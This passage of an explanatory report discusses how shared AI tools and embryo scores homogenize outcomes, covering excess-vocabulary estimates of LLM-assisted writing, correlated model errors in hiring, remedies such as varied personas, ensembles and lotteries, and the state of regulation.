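When nobody knows who uses a tool, researchers have to estimate uptake from the traces it leaves. AI models overuse certain words, such as "delves". Researchers can measure the share of scientific abstracts that contain such a word, project the pre-ChatGPT trend forward, and calculate how far the actual share exceeds the projection. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies this method to Korean and notes that the method needs no examples of AI text, only a series of texts from before AI.

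Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the example of the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50 percent of biomedical abstracts, but the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted only 33 percent. If AI had put the word into every abstract it touched, the share of AI-assisted abstracts would be

(observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25 percent

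The division is necessary because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. The 25 percent figure is a minimum because the true share is higher if only some AI-assisted abstracts contain the word.

Searching for a single word misses many AI-assisted texts, so the researchers looked for abstracts that contain at least one word from a longer list. If the list is well chosen, nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one, and the minimum estimate comes close to the true share of such texts. In simulations where the true share was known, this method was off by less than 2 percentage points.

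The results for about 1.2 million biomedical papers show how fast uptake grew:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), which introduced the method, found that at least 10 percent of 2024 abstracts were written or edited with AI. The newer estimate for that year is three times as high, mostly because the method improved. Other methods can be less stable. Two teams compared the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 with samples of AI text, but got 18 and 35 percent because they had generated their samples with different prompts and models.

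The new figures depend on what people would have written without AI, which gets harder to guess every year. Some authors may now copy AI's style without using it, while others avoid words like "delves" to avert suspicion. The estimates still roughly agree with a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70 percent of researchers said they used AI to help with writing.

Counting marker words can show how widely AI is used, but not whether it does harm. A paper counts as AI-assisted whether a chatbot fixed one paragraph or wrote all of it. But Holzwarth and colleagues found one sign of homogenization. Before 2023, authors in countries where most people aren't native English speakers used the marker words much less than authors in countries such as Britain and the US. By 2025 the two groups used them almost equally often, which many authors in the first group would call an improvement.

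### Waiting for one extra case in 625

Embryo selection leaves clear traces in DNA, but its effects on health would be very slow to appear. The estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos for education raises a child's risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0 to 1.16 percent comes from genetic scores, not from counting sick children. To check it directly, researchers would compare selected children with similar unselected ones. The number of children they need in each group is

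(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, called the study's power, at 80 percent. With risks of 0.01 and 0.0116, the study needs about 65,000 children per group, with roughly 650 expected cases in one group and 750 in the other.

The few hundred screened children born so far are not nearly enough to detect such a harm. If every American IVF couple selected embryos for education next year, researchers would have enough selected children, but would have to follow them into their thirties or beyond. If a third dropped out, the study would have to start with almost 100,000 in each group. Parents who pay for scores are also richer than average, so the comparison group would have to be children from similar families who used IVF without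 selecting.

At high uptake, the increase would be too large to mistake for chance. If half of all American parents selected, a year's births would eventually produce about 2,900 extra cases on top of 36,000, or 8 percent more. Chance alone would typically produce less than a tenth of that difference between two birth years. But changes in how doctors diagnose can easily shift the number of diagnosed cases by 8 percent over a few decades, and nobody could tell from the totals whether selection or diagnosis was responsible.

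Genetic scores offer a much faster check, because researchers can compute them at birth. Selecting the best of ten embryos raises a child's education score by about 1.09 standard deviations. The table shows how many newborns researchers would have to test from each of two birth years, one before selection began and one after:

| Uptake | Rise in the average score (standard deviations) | Newborns needed from each year |
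|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.545 | 53 |
| 10% | 0.109 | 1,300 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 132,000 |

Average scores can also shift because of migration or because some people have more children than others. Testing the parents as well makes it possible to separate these effects from selection. Without selection, children's scores equal the average of their parents' scores, on average across many families. If newborns score systematically higher than that, selection is probably the cause. This comparison would need about 330 families at 10 percent uptake and 33,000 at 1 percent.

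The same approach works for any side effect that has a score. Suppose the scores for education and bipolar disorder were correlated at 0.1 among siblings. Children selected for education would then have bipolar scores about 0.11 standard deviations higher than otherwise, and 1,300 children per group would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting it by counting diagnoses would require fifty times as many children and take decades longer.

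Scores can give early warning of some harms, but others have no score. Only medical records can confirm a harm, because a higher score doesn't mean that anyone has become ill.

Some countries already have most of the necessary records. Denmark has kept dried blood spots from nearly all newborns since the early 1980s, and the iPSYCH project has analyzed DNA from more than 100,000 of them and linked it to psychiatric diagnoses. Norway's MoBa study has followed about 114,000 children and holds DNA from many of their parents. But the sellers of embryo scores are American, and the US has no national health register of this kind. A 1992 law requires American fertility clinics to report their success rates to the government. These reports help couples choose a clinic but don't follow the children. No public registry seems to record which polygenic score parents used and what later happened to the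 child.

### The minimum data

Three kinds of records would make most of these harms detectable. The first kind shows who uses which tool, including the version and date. In the mock store, an update to one AI model moved large market shares between products, and a researcher who didn't know about the update couldn't have explained the change. Buyers often don't know what is inside a tool. *Picking on the Same Person* says commercial systems are so opaque that it is nearly impossible to tell which ones share parts, but adds that a high homogenization ratio could justify making companies disclose those parts.

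Detection also requires a baseline from before the tool spread, which nobody can collect afterwards. The word counts work only because scientists had published millions of abstracts before ChatGPT. It may already be too late to collect a baseline for many kinds of writing. When one team tried to collect human metaphors about time, most of the answers seemed to come from AI. A baseline for embryo selection can still be collected, since almost no parents have used embryo scores.

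The third is outcomes linked across decision makers. Suppose three firms each receive applications from the same 1,000 people and each reject 200. Anywhere from zero to 200 people could have been rejected by all three, and each firm's total would still be 200. Bommasani and colleagues could count repeated rejections only because one vendor held the records for 156 employers.

When privacy rules prevent linking records from different companies, researchers can instead compare rejection rates for whole groups, such as racial groups, without following anyone from firm to firm. But group rates are a poor substitute for linked individual records. In the census experiment, the homogenization ratio for racial groups stayed close to 1 even where the same individuals failed again and again.

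## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Several remedies work, but each suits only some kinds of harm. In experiments, rewarding writers for originality and giving them more varied AI suggestions both seemed to reduce sameness with few drawbacks. Buying from a different vendor helps less than one would hope, because different models make many of the same mistakes. Hardly any rules in 2026 deal with the combined effect of many people's choices.

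| How the harm arises | Remedies that can help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small side effects add up | Count the side effect in the score, tell users about it | Slightly less of what users wanted from the tool |
| Many users share a mistake | Separate data, different tools, combined tools, lotteries | More data or money, sometimes less accuracy |
| One person's gain depends on what others choose | Rewards for being different, varied suggestions, limits on use | Some quality or some freedom |

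Side effects that add up are the easiest to fix once someone has measured them. American dairy breeders did this by adding fertility to their selection index. A more accurate tool reduces shared mistakes but won't stop people from competing over height.

### Rewarding originality

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomized experiments and registered their main analysis in advance. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of the writers in each experiment had to consult GPT-5 mini at least once and could otherwise use it as they liked, while the other half wrote alone.

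Half of each group heard that only the most original texts would earn a bonus. The other half heard that everyone who met a quality standard would get one. (All of them later received the same bonus.) The table shows how much AI raised the average similarity between two texts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| | Bonus for quality | Bonus for originality |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | +0.062 | +0.043 |
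| Product pitches | +0.117 | +0.030 |

For the pitches, the originality bonus removed about three-quarters of AI's effect, with a plausible range from about 40 percent to all of it. Three other general measures of similarity put the reduction at 66 to 79 percent. Two measures designed to capture style put it at only 8 and 28 percent, so the bonus may have changed content more than style. For the stories, each group had only 50 people, so the difference between the two bonuses could easily be due to chance.

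Writers offered a bonus for originality still used the chatbot, but they copied less from it. In the typical pitch, 67 percent of the text came from the AI, compared with 87 percent when the bonus was for quality. Better prompts don't seem to explain the gain in variety. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50 percent longer on their prompts, but this made little difference, so most of the variety probably came from people's own editing. People with more experience of AI tended to copy more.

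Pitches written for originality had slightly lower technical quality, as graded by another AI model. They were still more varied than other pitches with the same grade, so the variety didn't come only from worse writing.

The instructions also told the story writers in the originality group to stand out as much as possible, which may have mattered as much as the money. A reward also works only if whoever pays it can recognize originality. College applicants already have strong reasons to stand out, but their essays expressed more similar ideas after ChatGPT's release, and readers rated those essays as more creative.

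### Ten personas instead of one

A company can also change what its tool suggests. Doshi and Hauser had randomly assigned each writer one of three topics and sent GPT-4 the same request for everyone with the same topic. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the experiment with ten personas who differed in traits such as cultural background, profession and style of thinking. They asked GPT-4o for 31 plots that each persona might write, all about an adventure on another planet, and kept the first 30.

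When the researchers sent GPT-4 the original request 30 times, the plots scored 91.0 out of 100 for similarity. Two plots by the same persona averaged 87.4, and two by different personas averaged 82.9. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose characters learn to use balloon animals to talk to aliens. The least distinctive was Elena, an entrepreneur from North America.

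The personas may not account for all of the added variety. Each persona's plots came from one request for a whole batch, which discourages repetition, while the comparison plots came from 30 separate requests to an older model. Either difference could also have made the personas' plots more varied.

Wan and Kalman then asked 100 people in Britain to write stories and analyzed 97 of them. Some wrote alone, and the others could see either one plot or up to five, drawn at random from the 300. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, one AI idea had raised a story's similarity to its group by 0.87 points. In this experiment, one AI plot lowered similarity by 0.49 points, though this drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two experiments' results is unlikely to be due to chance. In one analysis, the stories with one AI plot appeared more varied than those written alone, but a more cautious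 test didn't confirm this.

This remedy costs almost nothing, since the company only has to change the request its software sends. The experiment measured variety, though, so it doesn't show whether unusual plots improve people's stories as much as ordinary ones do. Also, if a million writers drew from the same 300 plots, about 3,300 would get each one.

### Separate models from one dataset

Suppose five employers train their hiring models on the same records. If training on those records causes the models to misjudge an applicant, all five employers may reject that person. Cohen and colleagues study how employers could avoid this without collecting five datasets.

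Five employers could make it less likely that they all wrongly reject the same applicant by splitting the training records into five parts and each using a model trained on a different part. But each model would make more mistakes because it would be trained on fewer people. Suppose a model trained on all the records has a 2 percent chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, and a model trained on a fifth of them has a 10 percent chance. If the employers share the first model, there is a 2 percent chance that all five wrongly reject the applicant. Splitting the records reduces that chance to 1 in 100,000, but raises the applicant's expected number of wrongful rejections from 0.1 to 0.5.

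The other method lets every model learn from all the records:

1. Choose a learning program that uses random numbers during training. A starting number called the seed determines all of them.
2. Make sure that, with the same seed, the program almost always gives a person the same answer even when it trains on a different sample of records. Call the chance that two such answers differ ρ.
3. Train five models on the full dataset, each with its own seed, and give one to each employer.

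Because the program gives such stable answers, a model's mistakes about a person depend only slightly on the records the employers share and mostly on the seed, which differs from one employer to the next. The stability therefore need not make the five models more alike.

Let q be the chance that a single model is wrong about the applicant, averaged over seeds and samples. A seed that is usually wrong is wrong at least half the time, so no more than 2q of the seeds can be like that. Some other seeds may depart from their usual answer on a particular dataset. If the program is stable, few seeds do so on most datasets, and the proof limits them to a share of √ρ. For k models this gives

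chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

The limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.0001 and five models, the limit is 0.21⁵, or about one in 2,400, and it holds for at least 99 percent of datasets. With one shared model, the chance is one in ten.

The amount of data needed for such stability grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 100 million in this example, whereas five separate samples need only five times as much data as one. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider splitting more practical unless someone needs stable answers for another reason.

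Neither method can recover information that the records don't contain. The employers need about 4,600 records to have only a 1 percent chance of missing a group that makes up one in a thousand people, however many models they train. Cohen and colleagues prove their results for yes-or-no decisions and leave open what happens when the models share a component, as they do when employers adapt the same language model.

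### Does another vendor make different mistakes?

An employer that wants an opinion independent of its rivals' might buy its model from a different company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how independent such opinions are by comparing more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers.

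In one public set of results for 71 models, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In another set, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People might agree on them too, but the study includes no human answers for comparison.

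Among the 71 models, agreement between two models was only about 2 percentage points higher when they came from the same company, but about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Employers who each buy the best model may therefore end up with similar mistakes even if they use different vendors. In the larger set, however, a shared company and a shared basic design each added about 7 points.

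A buyer also can't tell from their names which models are alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They then had 20 models rate résumés for 30 jobs and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms with the same job description share one ranking, they interview the same quarter, and 75 percent of applicants get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3 percent would get none (0.75²⁰). Using different models therefore reduced exclusion a lot, though not nearly as much as unrelated rankings would. Some of the 20 percent may have been unsuited to the job.

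More variety didn't always lead to better hires. In a simulated market where each firm hired one person, sharing a single randomly chosen model gave the worst results of the arrangements that used AI. The best results came from using each AI company's latest model, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did. Their accuracy made up for the lost variety. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may give different figures.

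### Combining many tools into one

Firms could average the scores from different tools and all use the result, called an ensemble, instead of using the tools separately. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an ensemble keeps most of the benefits of variety because every decision draws on all the available information. In their simulation of 200 rounds of hiring, firms that shared an ensemble hired much better people than firms that started with separate information.

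An ensemble can also make cheating less worthwhile. Suppose an applicant can either learn a trick that adds 10 points to one of five scores, or improve a real skill and gain 3 points on each of the five. The trick raises the average by 2 points and the skill raises it by 3.

How much accuracy improves when tools are combined depends on how independent their errors are. By the formula for the variance of an average, combining 15 equally good tools cuts the typical error by 74 percent if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 15 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.7.

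Voting can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the most common answer among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

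Building an ensemble for hiring would also be expensive. One firm may give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media, and someone would have to collect both kinds of data for every applicant. Hedden and Raghavan concede that this may not be worth the effort. If the separate opinions come from human managers, asking all of them about every applicant would defeat the purpose of using software. Competing firms also have little reason to share the information that gives them an advantage.

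An ensemble makes fewer mistakes, but if every firm uses the same one, they all make the same mistakes, so a person rejected by one firm doesn't get a second chance at another.

### Lotteries near the cutoff

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose that decision makers leave part of the choice to chance. They borrow an argument from the philosopher John Broome that if two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, a coin toss is fairer than giving it to one of them without a lottery. Broome thinks a patient with a slightly weaker claim should still get a slightly smaller chance, rather than none.

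Scores are also less certain than they look. Jain and colleagues cite a standard census dataset that researchers use to predict who has a high income. In it, 95 percent of people have the same recorded characteristics as someone in the other income group, so no model could reliably separate the high earners among them from the low earners.

Suppose a firm can interview ten applicants. Eight are clear favorites, each with an 80 percent chance of being a good worker. The other two will come from a group of six whose chances are 62, 61, 60, 59, 58 and 57 percent. If the firm takes the top two, it can expect 7.63 good workers among its ten interviewees. If it draws two of the six at random, it can expect 7.59, about half a percent fewer.

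The lottery changes much more for the applicants. If five firms use the same score without a lottery, two of the six applicants get five interviews each and the other four get none. If each firm holds its own draw, every applicant has a one-in-three chance at each firm and only a 13 percent chance of getting no interviews. The two top scorers do worse, since each can now expect 1.7 interviews instead of five. The firms must draw separately, because a single shared draw would again leave four applicants with no interviews.

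A lottery among everyone would lower the quality of selections far more. Jain and colleagues describe one in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. Suppose ten applicants have an 80 percent chance of being good workers, 90 others have a 30 percent chance, and the firm treats these chances as their claims. The first person drawn will probably be one of the 90, and has on average only a 41 percent chance of being good. Limiting the lottery to people whom the score can't tell apart avoids most of this loss.

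Schools, medical schools and hospitals have already used lotteries to allocate places and COVID-19 treatments. Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that fairness requires lotteries in hiring. They find Broome's claim that the second-best candidate is owed a chance far from obvious, and note that he offers little argument for it. Even if he is right, they add, a lottery can be further from the ideal than no lottery. If two people ought to have chances of 90 and 10 percent, giving the job to the first comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

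### Trying options that look second best

A tool can also vary its ranking to find and correct its mistakes. One standard method ranks options by how good they might plausibly be instead of by the best estimate. Suppose a recruiting site estimates that Ana's profile will interest 70 percent of recruiters, give or take 5 points, and that Ben's will interest 65 percent, give or take 15. The method shows Ben first because his figure could plausibly be as high as 80 percent, compared with 75 percent for Ana. If recruiters ignore him, his estimate becomes more certain and he drops down the list.

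Hedden and Raghavan cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that tested this method on a large company's interview and hiring data. The method selected a more demographically diverse group than methods that ranked people only by estimated quality, because there was more uncertainty about minority candidates.

Deliberate experiments sometimes show today's recruiters Ben when Ana is probably the better candidate, and part of the benefit goes to people who search later. A company might therefore experiment too little. Less experimentation is needed where users differ in their tastes or often ignore the ranking, because their choices then provide the missing information.

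### Who watches for shared reliance?

Financial regulators come closest to monitoring reliance on a shared tool. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up, listed dependence on the same suppliers and more similar market behavior among the risks of AI. A year later it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI.

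In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of the risks posed by the most advanced AI. He urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies," according to Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. This warning is mainly about cyberattacks. A different danger is that many banks' models might make the same bad decision, such as selling the same shares on the same day, even when their computers are working properly.

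In November the FSB followed with 12 recommended "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*). The European Union goes further with suppliers, and since January 2025 has required its banks and insurers to keep registers of their technology contracts, which regulators use to identify suppliers that too many firms depend on. Regulators can see from a register that fifty banks use one supplier, but not whether the banks' models make the same mistakes, and no authority appears to publish a measure of that overlap.

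Hiring has even less oversight. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but auditing each tool separately can't show whether every tool rejects the same people. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman have proposed banning any one company or algorithm from dominating an entire sector of hiring or lending. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that such a ban could leave many shared mistakes in place, because models from different companies also err on the same cases. As an easier first step, Kim and colleagues propose that operators of public leaderboards, which already hold many models' answers to the same questions, also publish how often the models' errors overlap.

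### Rules for embryo scores

The US has no federal law specifically on polygenic embryo scores. Laboratories must be certified, but certification doesn't show that a score predicts what its seller claims. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration adopted a rule that would have phased in its review of many laboratory-made tests, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. Clinics don't have to follow ASRM's advice against offering the scores, and the advertising watchdog that criticized Nucleus relies on companies to cooperate.

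In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved, such as cystic fibrosis, and may not select embryos using polygenic scores. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some couples were getting around the ban by using data protection law to get their embryos' raw genetic data from British clinics and then paying Herasight to score it.

Neither British nor American rules address what happens if many parents select on the same score. British regulators consider how serious a condition would be for the child, and American oversight deals mostly with laboratory quality and advertising. A duty to report how selecting on a score shifts other traits would burden parents much less than a ban. It would suit these side effects because most of them fall on the buyers' own children. It would do little about a race for height, because parents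 who knew about the race could still want a taller child.
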